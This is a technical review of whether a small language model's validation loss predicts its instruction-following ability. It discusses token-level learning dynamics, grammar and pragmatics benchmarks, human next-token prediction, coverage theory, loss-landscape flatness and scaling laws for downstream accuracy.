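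A lower average loss can also come from better predictions of the tokens a builder cares about. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), models that began training with smaller random weights reached a lower loss. The improvement came from large gains on a minority of tokens, mainly ones whose prediction depended on earlier context. Those gains seem useful for reading a long request, though the analysis covered token predictions and not instruction following.

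### What models learn early and late

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) made one of the first detailed studies of how individual tokens contribute to a falling loss. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens and measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens.

| Path of the token's loss | Share of tokens |
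|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then low | 26% |
| Low, then high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Predictions improved markedly on only about a quarter of the tokens and got worse on roughly one in eight. These shares may not hold for a model trained from scratch, since TinyLlama had already been through general pretraining. Lin and colleagues also tried training only on the 60% of tokens where the model lagged furthest behind a reference model trained on selected mathematical text. Average accuracy on mathematics tests, with worked examples in the prompt, rose from 21.6% to 38.1%. Some of the gain may have come from the better data used to train the reference model. Still, the result suggests that weighting every token equally, as the loss does, is a poor match for at least one skill that users want, though the tests did not directly measure instruction following.

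Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, studied pretraining from scratch in more than 110 runs, with models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The average loss falls smoothly, but the loss on a single token tends to stay level, drop over a short stretch of training and then level off again. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token:

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\right]$$

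Here t is the training step, $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the token's loss after the drop, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ is its steepness, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The token's learning time, $\tau_i$, is the step at which its loss is halfway through the drop. The average loss looks smooth because the losses of individual tokens drop at different times, many early and fewer and fewer later.

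Loss falls early in training on frequent tokens and on tokens that a model can predict from a few preceding words, and later on rare tokens and those that need a long context. On average, it falls first on tokens from books, papers and general web pages, then on those from mathematics and factual text, and last on those from question answering, reasoning and code. This order suggests that models learn much of basic grammar early, because it involves frequent words and short contexts, and that later reductions in loss come mostly from other things. The evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues did not sort tokens by grammatical role, and some grammar depends on words that are far apart.

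*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that three simple statistics largely account for what language models predict throughout training: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. The second statistic reflects some grammar, since "they are" is more common than "they is". It also reflects set phrases and facts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

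### Perplexity as a guide to grammar

Loss could be a good measure of grammar even if it also measures many other things. Researchers usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie" from BLiMP, a widely used test. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a lower perplexity. The test uses no instructions, so it works on base models.

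Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, compared perplexity with results on 34 sets of grammar tests. They trained several kinds of model on between 1 and 42 million tokens of news text, including an LSTM, which is an older recurrent network, and a network that also learned from diagrams of sentence structure. The LSTM had lower (better) perplexity at every data size, but the network trained with diagrams scored clearly higher on grammar. With the most data, the LSTM's perplexity was 57 and the other network's was 70, a difference of about 0.2 nats per word. The two measures sometimes agreed, as with the GPT-2 models trained on the two larger datasets, which had both the best perplexity and the best grammar scores.

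Two later comparisons found similar disagreements between perplexity and grammar scores. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021), models trained on the same data had nearly the same perplexity but very different grammar scores, although more data improved both measures. In *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022), some models had better perplexity than others but worse grammar scores. All three studies included models that were explicitly trained on sentence structure, so the two measures might agree more closely among ordinary transformers.

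The BabyLM Challenge, whose standard tracks limit training to 10 or 100 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026), provides newer evidence on small models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that larger models did not generally do better on BLiMP. RoBERTa, a 2019 model, beat Llama 2, which has far more parameters and was trained on far more data. But RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so this result does not compare two next-token losses. More data did help ELC-BERT, a BabyLM entry. Its BLiMP score was 80% after 10 million words and 85% after 100 million, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026).

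*Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) reports a more direct test, which came about by accident. Badly matched settings caused a BabyLM model's loss to rise sharply during training and never recover. The model did poorly on the grammar benchmark BLiMP but remarkably well on several other tests in the challenge. On one of those, which involves turning adjectives into nouns, an untrained model scored about 78. Very high loss therefore went with poor grammar, and the surprisingly good scores are stronger evidence that the tests are weak than that high loss is useful.

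Results also depend on which part of grammar a test covers. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) tested 77 models on Quebec French and found that grammar scores rose strongly with model size. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tested models in 33 languages on words like "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question around them. Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters only matched Goldfish models, which are small single-language models trained on 100 megabytes of text. Correct answers can also be misleading. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) found that models sometimes prefer the right sentence even though the key word accounts for little of the difference in perplexity.

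Answering questions about grammar requires instruction following as well as grammatical knowledge. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reviews work showing that tuned models can assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones and still fail to identify the grammatical sentence when asked.

### Tests of implied meaning

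Ruis and colleagues designed a test of pragmatics that works much like a minimal pair. In one exchange, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday, and he replies "I have to work". Two versions of the exchange are compared, one ending with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes", and the model passes if it gives the correct version a higher probability. The test has 600 exchanges, each in six wordings. Random guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

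The two versions differ in one word, so the result depends on a single prediction. If a model raises the probability of "no" from 0.3 to 0.6, the loss on that token falls by 0.69 nats, but the average loss over a 1,000-token text falls by only 0.0007 nats.

Without examples in the prompt, the base models scored between 51% and 61%. The clearest comparison is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model. Without examples, the base version scored 58.5% and the tuned version 60.2%. With five examples in the prompt, the base version rose to 65.1% and the tuned version to 75.4%. Both versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining loss can't explain the difference. Ruis and colleagues think the examples mainly showed the tuned model what form of answer to give, because examples with random answers worked just as well.

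The original study's conclusion that pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding is now out of date. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test without examples on newer base models. GPT-3's score is from the original study.

| Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% |
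| OLMo-2-13B | 70.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 75.5% |

Qwen3-0.6B beat GPT-3 with about 1/300 as many parameters. Next-token training can evidently teach a model a lot about implied meaning, although newer pretraining data may also include more text that resembles instructions. Within Qwen3, accuracy rises with size, which fits the idea that loss tracks ability across sizes, as do the results of Farajidizaji and Raina. However, neither study of implied meaning reported the models' losses.

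Yu and colleagues also measured pragmatic ability at different stages of training with their own 1,300-item test. In each item, the model explains what a speaker meant by a reply and why the speaker might prefer it to an alternative. GPT-4.1 judged which model's explanation was better. The smallest model they tested at every stage was OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses 1 billion for each token. After SFT, it beat its base version 67.6% of the time, and after preference training, it beat the base version 80.3% of the time. SFT did not always help, since the base version of OLMo-2-32B beat the SFT version 56.7% of the time.

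These results probably overstate the gain in pragmatic understanding. The test requires a written explanation, so a tuned model may do better because it follows the prompt more closely rather than because it understands the speaker better.

### People as next-token predictors

People follow instructions well but are worse than small language models at predicting the next token, which suggests that low loss isn't necessary for following instructions. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token of web pages. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice hardly helped.

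The researchers estimated human perplexity in a second game, where players judged which of two candidate tokens was the real one and how likely it was. People did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This estimate is rough, because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities and the game allowed only eleven answers. Unfamiliar tokens also put people at a disadvantage. In the first game, counting only whole-word tokens narrowed the gap between people and models considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may do better because they store more general knowledge than a person does.

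Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between predicting and writing. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread probability correctly over all the plausible ones. Low loss is therefore not necessary for following instructions, at least for people. It isn't sufficient either, since a base model with 125 million parameters predicts the next token better than people do but would make a very poor assistant. However, people learn language by other routes, while small models get most of their abilities from pretraining. So although a model with human-level loss would probably be a bad assistant, loss could still be useful for comparing models.

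The experiment also counts against the claim that loss mainly measures grammar. The players presumably knew English grammar, so if the claim were true, they should have come close to the models. They mostly lacked a good estimate of which acceptable word a particular writer had chosen. Grammar may account for much of what a model learns at first, but it seems to be a small part of a well-trained model's remaining loss. A better objection to validation loss is that it weights tokens by how often they occur, and tokens that depend on a speaker's intent are probably rare in ordinary text. When two small models differ by 0.02 nats, the one with the lower loss may be better at interpreting requests or only at predicting names.

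## Mathematical reasons why a lower loss need not mean better behaviour

A model with a lower loss can become a worse assistant even if the held-out text consists entirely of requests and good responses. One reason is that the loss is an average, so it can hide bad failures on a small share of requests. Another is that the loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, and further training can affect two models differently even when those probabilities are identical.

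### Coverage

Developers can improve a model's answers by sampling N responses and keeping the best one, which they call best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning also relies on the model's own responses. Neither method works if the model almost never produces a good response. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this risk with the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

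Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data, $\pi_D$ is the distribution that the data came from, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If $\text{Cov}_{16}$ is 0.2, the model gives a fifth of the responses at most 1/16 of their probability under $\pi_D$.

The logarithm of the ratio is the model's shortfall on a response, in nats. $\text{Cov}_N$ is the share of responses with a shortfall of at least ln N. The mean shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. A model's expected loss, summed over the tokens of a response, equals this divergence plus the entropy of the data, which is the same for every model. The model with the lowest summed loss therefore has the smallest mean shortfall, but best-of-N sampling depends on how often the shortfall is large.

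The two are related, because a small mean leaves little room for large shortfalls. For N above e, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

### A model with lower loss and worse coverage

Suppose model A is 2 nats short on every prompt, so it gives each response in the data a probability about 7 times too low. Model B gives exactly the correct probabilities on 80% of prompts but is 8 nats short on the other 20%, where its probabilities are about 3,000 times too low. B has the lower loss, because its mean shortfall is 1.6 nats and A's is 2.0. But at N = 16 the threshold is ln 16, or about 2.8 nats, which B exceeds on 20% of prompts and A never reaches.

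To see what this means in practice, suppose each prompt has a single good response, which is the one in the data. The chance of finding it depends on the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 44.1% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| 64 | 99.99% | 80.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85.7% |

B is far better for a user who sees one response, but A is better with 12 or more attempts. A may also be the better starting point for reinforcement learning, because for every prompt it produces the good response some of the time. B would almost never get a reward on a fifth of the prompts, unless what it learned from the others carried over.

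The bound is too loose to help much here. For A it is 1.13, which is no restriction because a share cannot exceed 1. For B it is 0.90, while the true figure is 0.2. Chen and colleagues show that the divergence alone cannot give a much tighter bound, because some pairs of distributions nearly reach this one.

Nobody knows the distribution of real text, so developers can't calculate either the divergence or the coverage profile directly. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that needs only the candidates' probabilities. For each candidate and each rival, the developer finds the share of held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate does. The candidate whose largest share is smallest wins. A gives about 400 times as much probability as B on a fifth of prompts, so with N = 16, B's largest share is 20%. B never gives more than about 7 times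 as much as A, so A's largest share is zero and A wins.

### Longer responses

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so shortfalls in log-probability add up. A model that is 0.02 nats short on each token is 2 nats short over 100 tokens and 20 nats short over 1,000. Validation loss is an average per token, so large differences between whole responses look small. If the responses in the example were 100 tokens long, A and B would differ by only 0.004 nats per token.

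Coverage need not get worse as responses get longer, because all of the growth in the divergence may come from a fixed share of prompts. If the responses were ten times as long and B's shortfall on its bad prompts rose from 8 nats to 80, its mean shortfall would rise from 1.6 nats to 16, but it would still fail on only a fifth of prompts.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, while coverage did not change with length. However, they fixed the share of difficult graphs at 6% for every length, which made this result likely. If errors were spread evenly over tokens, coverage would also worsen with length. At 0.02 nats per token, for example, a 100-token response passes the test at N = 16, but a 150-token response fails.

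### When coverage predicts success better than loss

In another version of the task, each graph had a start node, eight layers of four nodes each and a target node. Four paths were valid, and the model had to give the one in the data. For 90% of graphs, the right path followed a rule about odd and even node numbers, and for the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working it out was too hard for the model.

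Chen and colleagues first trained the model on a more even mixture of graphs and then fine-tuned it on this one. The divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved and then deteriorated as the model lost the rarer rule. They scored each checkpoint on whether at least one of N attempts gave the right path. Divergence and coverage predicted this about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Selecting checkpoints by tournament also gave better ones than selecting them by lowest divergence.

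A simplified calculation shows how loss can fall while behaviour gets worse. Suppose a model is choosing between two paths, one for each rule, but can't detect which rule applies. If it chooses each path half the time, the right path always gets half the probability it should, and the divergence is 0.69 nats. If it learns to choose the common rule 90% of the time, the divergence falls to 0.33 nats, but the right path gets only a tenth of the probability it should when the rare rule applies. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 95.7%.

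The researchers designed the task to create this conflict and measured path-finding, not instruction following. A small model might face a similar conflict between common web text and rarer material, such as careful replies to requests, but the experiment can't show how often that happens.

Results from ordinary language models provide some support for the link between sampling and later training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to pretraining checkpoints and tested them on mathematics problems. Models that were more likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts before reinforcement learning were generally more likely to do so afterwards.

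### How far instruction tuning fits the theory

The coverage argument assumes that the training data already contain good responses to the prompts that matter. If only a tenth of the data's responses to a prompt are good, the same guarantee allows only a tenth as many coverage failures. Ordinary web text may contain very few good replies to a request such as "summarise this in three bullet points without commas". Newer pretraining mixtures that include instruction-like text fit the assumption better.

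The argument also assumes that post-training works by sampling responses and selecting among them. Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints, which Pyatkin and colleagues used to raise IFEval scores, fits this assumption well. SFT does not, because the developer supplies good responses, and the model can learn them even if it would almost never have produced them itself. A base model that tends to follow a question with more questions has poor coverage of direct answers, but SFT can correct that. For a model that goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning, coverage after SFT matters more than coverage after pretraining.

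Good coverage at the start of reinforcement learning may not last. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best response. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, can then make that response exponentially unlikely by moving probability to responses that are good but not the best. The average reward keeps rising while this happens. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent the problem, but regularly replacing the base model in that penalty with the model's latest version reduces it.

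### Equal loss with different weights

If two models agree on the probability of every response, they have the same coverage, but their weights may still differ in ways that affect tuning. A toy example is a model whose output is the product of two weights and whose loss is half the squared distance between the output and 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1 and a loss of zero. If each weight then shifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss rises on average by about 0.01 from the first setting, which is flatter, and by about 0.5 from the second.

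For small random shifts with standard deviation σ in each weight, the average rise at a minimum is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\epsilon)]-L(\theta)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H)$$

where θ stands for the weights, ε for the shifts and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace, Tr(H), adds up the curvature in every direction, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum. In the toy example it is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second.

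Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, give a formula that helps explain why curvature could matter for a new task:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta^*)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2 c$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the nearest set of weights that is locally best for the task, d is its distance from the pretrained weights, and c is the curvature of the task's loss along the line between them. The pretrained model does better on the task if it starts closer to $\theta^*$ or if the curvature is lower. But researchers often measure the flatness of the pretraining loss instead, which may differ from that of the task's loss. Flatness also has a weakness as a measure, since rescaling the weights in the toy example changes it greatly without changing the output.

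Optimisers favour some solutions over others with the same loss, which researchers call implicit bias. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser for large models, drifts towards flatter minima. Each step uses a small random batch of text. Because text is never fully predictable, the steps remain noisy even after the loss has stopped falling. At a minimum, this noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and its average effect is to move the weights along the set of minima, Γ, towards a smaller trace:

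$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\tfrac{1}{4}\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\text{Tr}(H(\theta))$$

The proof assumes very small steps and a model that has already reached the lowest possible loss. Developers train real language models under very different conditions. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that during pretraining, noisier updates tend to lead to wider basins and less noisy updates to deeper ones with lower loss, so a learning-rate schedule may lower the loss while making the basin less flat.

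### Experiments at matched loss

Liu and colleagues provided early evidence that models with the same pretraining loss can differ on later tasks. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models learned to fill in a missing token instead of predicting the next one, and the later tasks were classification, not instruction following. In one set of tasks, the models had to identify hidden grammatical categories in sentences from an artificial grammar.

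| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the best possible loss but the worst accuracy. Its internal representation contained only the correct token probabilities, which were less useful to a simple classifier than the features a normally trained model learned.

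In these experiments, flatter models were more accurate. On a third task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the deliberately harmed one. Among models of different sizes with almost the same loss, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6. Continuing to train after the loss had levelled off also reduced the trace, and raised accuracy by 1.6 points on one artificial dataset and 4.0 on another.

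Liu and colleagues analysed exactly a simple language in which each sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must fill in a missing one. The model can do this by counting, since two left brackets and one right bracket mean that a right bracket is missing. It can also do it by combining many random features whose contributions largely cancel out. Both methods give zero loss, but the second is less flat, because small changes to the weights upset the cancellation. They proved that the flattest solution counts brackets and, with high probability, transfers perfectly to a new task of measuring the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets.

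These results prove that models with the same loss can differ in usefulness. They are weaker evidence about real small models, which don't reach the lowest possible loss on natural text and aren't deliberately trained to do badly on later tasks.

Newer experiments with ordinary pretraining test Nexus, a change to the optimiser that encourages updates from different data sources to point in the same direction. This should bring the best weights for each source closer together. A model with 3 billion parameters had a loss of 1.606 when trained without Nexus and 1.602 with it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 44% to 59%, and the average over eight benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 40.3%, though one science benchmark fell by 3.2 points. With a stronger Nexus setting, the loss was 1.622, higher than without Nexus, but average accuracy was also slightly higher, at 37.7%.

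The researchers attribute these gains to shorter distances between minima, not to flatness. The Nexus model's average loss on the benchmark tasks themselves was also 0.032 nats lower, so the improvement did show up in a loss measured on more relevant text. None of the benchmarks measured open-ended instruction following.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested flatness after SFT, mostly on models too large to count as small. They compared 224 tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models on customers' own tasks. With the base model, data and tuning method held fixed, the rank correlation between validation loss after tuning and task quality was between −0.38 and −0.88. Flatness added no reliable information. But when they compared eight checkpoints trained with two different optimisers, flatter models tended to score higher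 on IFEval. The rank correlation with IFEval score was −0.71 for the curvature measure and −0.36 for loss. With only eight checkpoints, a correlation as strong as −0.71 would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and these were tuning losses rather than pretraining losses, so the result is only a hint that flatness after pretraining might matter for instruction following.

### Why lower loss still tends to help

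Training to minimise loss also tends to improve coverage, because the logarithm penalises large failures heavily. If a model gives a response 1/1,000 of its true probability, its loss on that response is 6.9 nats higher than the true distribution's. Lower losses on other responses can't fully offset this on average, because no model has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. With enough data, a model that fails on many responses will therefore have a higher loss than one that matches the true distribution.

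*The Coverage Principle* turns this reasoning into a guarantee for the model that fits n training examples best. Roughly,

$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\ln N}+C_{\text{coarse}}$$

The first term reflects the difficulty of estimating probabilities precisely. The second reflects responses that the model could not learn at all because the data were too sparse. Both terms shrink with more data, and neither depends explicitly on the length of the response.

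Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose a response has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model learns from 500 examples. The response has a 61% chance of never appearing among them. In that case, the best-fitting model gives it zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite, but coverage fails on only one response in a thousand.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for a simplified kind of preference training that keeps the model close to its pretrained version. In this setting, the accuracy of the pretrained model's token predictions affects how plausible the final model's text is and how many options are effectively available to post-training.

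The coverage guarantee assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and small models have less capacity to do this than large ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. One of two models has no coverage failures and the other has some, but choosing the model with the lower training loss gives the worse one at least a quarter of the time. They also prove that training a simplified language model with plain SGD can lead to worse coverage on longer responses, and that limiting the size of each update removes this dependence on length.

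The bound on coverage also tightens as the divergence falls. At N = 1,000, a divergence of 2 nats per response allows failures on up to 34% of responses, while 0.3 nats allows them on at most 5%. Real models' divergences over long responses may be too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Still, a large reduction in loss allows fewer serious failures, whereas the small difference of 0.4 nats between models A and B could easily accompany either better or worse coverage.

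## Comparisons across model sizes, where lower loss usually goes with better performance

Validation loss is most likely to be a good proxy when comparing models of different sizes. Training a bigger model on more text is the surest way to lower loss by a large amount, and a large drop leaves less room for serious failures. The evidence that the proxy works across sizes is strong, but almost all of it concerns task accuracy rather than instruction following, and most of it comes from base models not tuned to follow instructions.

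### Different sizes at the same loss

Larger models have both lower loss and better scores, so a correlation between loss and scores can't show whether loss matters or only size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, separated loss from size by comparing models of different sizes at the same loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, keeping the text, tokeniser and architecture the same. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 English and Chinese datasets, including trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and school mathematics.

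On each dataset, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. A small model late in its training did about as well as a large model that had reached the same loss much earlier. A further 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, gave the same result. Among models trained on the same text, then, size seems to make little difference to accuracy at a given loss.

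The rank correlation between loss and score was about −0.95 or stronger on ten of the datasets and about −0.8 on the other two, both exam tests. These figures somewhat overstate how well loss predicts performance. Nearly everything improves over a long training run, so any quantity that changes steadily would correlate with the scores.

On the exam and mathematics datasets, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. That number applies only to this text and tokeniser. The 28 additional models all stayed close to guessing on these datasets, so differences in loss between them had no visible effect. The threshold remained on the exam datasets when Du and colleagues scored the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers.

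The experiment shows that a model's average pretraining loss and its loss on the right answer fall together when only the size of the model and the amount of text change. The definition of pretraining loss doesn't guarantee this, because most of the documents in the average have nothing to do with the question, while the probability of a right answer depends on the model's loss on that answer.

### Average error as a function of loss

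Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, turned this kind of curve into a formula for prediction. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web-based datasets, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. Their first formula gives the loss from the training computation C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

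$$L(C,M)=E+\left(aM^{\eta}+bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

E is the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach, and a, b and η are constants fitted to the results. A second formula gives the average share of wrong answers from the loss:

$$\text{Err}(L)=\epsilon-k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here ε is the error of a very bad model, and k and γ are also fitted. An equal drop in loss removes more error when the loss is already low. With invented constants of ε = 0.85, k = 4 and γ = 1, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 removes 2.1 percentage points of error, and lowering it from 2.5 to 2.4 removes 3.5.

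The researchers fitted the second formula to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the average error on 17 tasks. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama dataset, the prediction differed from the true error by 0.05%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 640 tokens per parameter, which is closer to how developers train small models, it differed by 3.6%. When the researchers left the largest of the six models out of the fit, the difference for the 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

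Performance on individual tasks was much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, the prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. The average can still be accurate because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance, which removed tasks on which small models scored close to chance.

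The averages are somewhat reassuring for someone who wants a generally capable base model, but predicting one ability, such as following instructions, means predicting performance on an individual task.

### Predicting one task in two steps

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict performance on individual tasks from a more specific loss instead of the general one. They trained 16 small models, in four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter at each size. They used these to predict the accuracy of two much larger OLMo 2 base models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of data. Together, the small models took about 1% of the computation of the large ones.

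The method first predicts the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers alone, in bits per byte. One HellaSwag question describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the correct ending she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, and only the words of that ending count towards the task loss. The formula uses the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

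$$L_{\text{task}}(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The second step converts the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L_{\text{task}})=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L_{\text{task}}-L_0)}}+b$$

The constants a, b, k and $L_0$ set the curve's height, floor, steepness and midpoint, respectively, with k negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. The curve is flat near chance at high loss and levels off near the maximum at low loss. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the curve separately for each task, using about 1,400 checkpoints from the small models.

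On four of the eight tasks, the predictions for both large models were within 2 points of the true accuracy. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D, without the intermediate loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

General loss, measured on web text from a dataset called C4, did better than one might expect as the intermediate step. These are the relative errors in predicted accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter model:

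| Test | Using task loss | Using general loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.4% | 1.9% |

General loss was clearly the better predictor on ARC-Easy. It was also better on the harder ARC-Challenge for the 7-billion-parameter model, where its error was 1.4%, against 16.9% for task loss. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that the web text may overlap in subject with some of the tests. They still recommend task loss, because general loss may fail on subjects unlike the web text, and because task loss did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and so the least noise. The case against general loss is therefore that it's less dependable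 across tasks.

Some tasks were hard to predict from any loss because their scores were unstable. Over the last ten checkpoints of one small model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on MMLU and almost a point on OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions. Tasks whose losses varied more between checkpoints also tended to have larger prediction errors.

The tests did not measure whether a model can respond in a required form, which matters for instruction following, because the researchers scored each question by checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability. When they instead listed the options in the prompt and looked for the letter of the right one, small models stayed near chance, and the ability appeared only at several billion parameters. Knowledge of the answer can therefore improve smoothly as loss falls, while the ability to give that answer in the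 requested form appears suddenly. Newer small models train on far more data and may acquire this ability at a smaller size.

### Chess models after reinforcement learning

All of these studies tested base models, but people use models that have been trained further. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied small models at every stage of training, using chess instead of ordinary language. Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pretrained to predict the next move in up to 52 billion tokens of human games. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught them to write out several possible lines of play before choosing one. During reinforcement learning, the models attempted chess puzzles and got a reward only if every move was correct.

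Running reinforcement learning is expensive, so the researchers limited it to four sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. They summarised the 36 combinations with one formula:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pre}})+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first attempt, $L_{\text{pre}}$ is its validation loss on human games, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. When $C_{\text{RL}}$ equals the reference amount $C_{\text{ref}}$, the second term is zero, so R depends only on $L_{\text{pre}}$. Each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$ adds g points to R, and g grows mainly with the number of pretraining tokens T and slightly with the number of parameters N.

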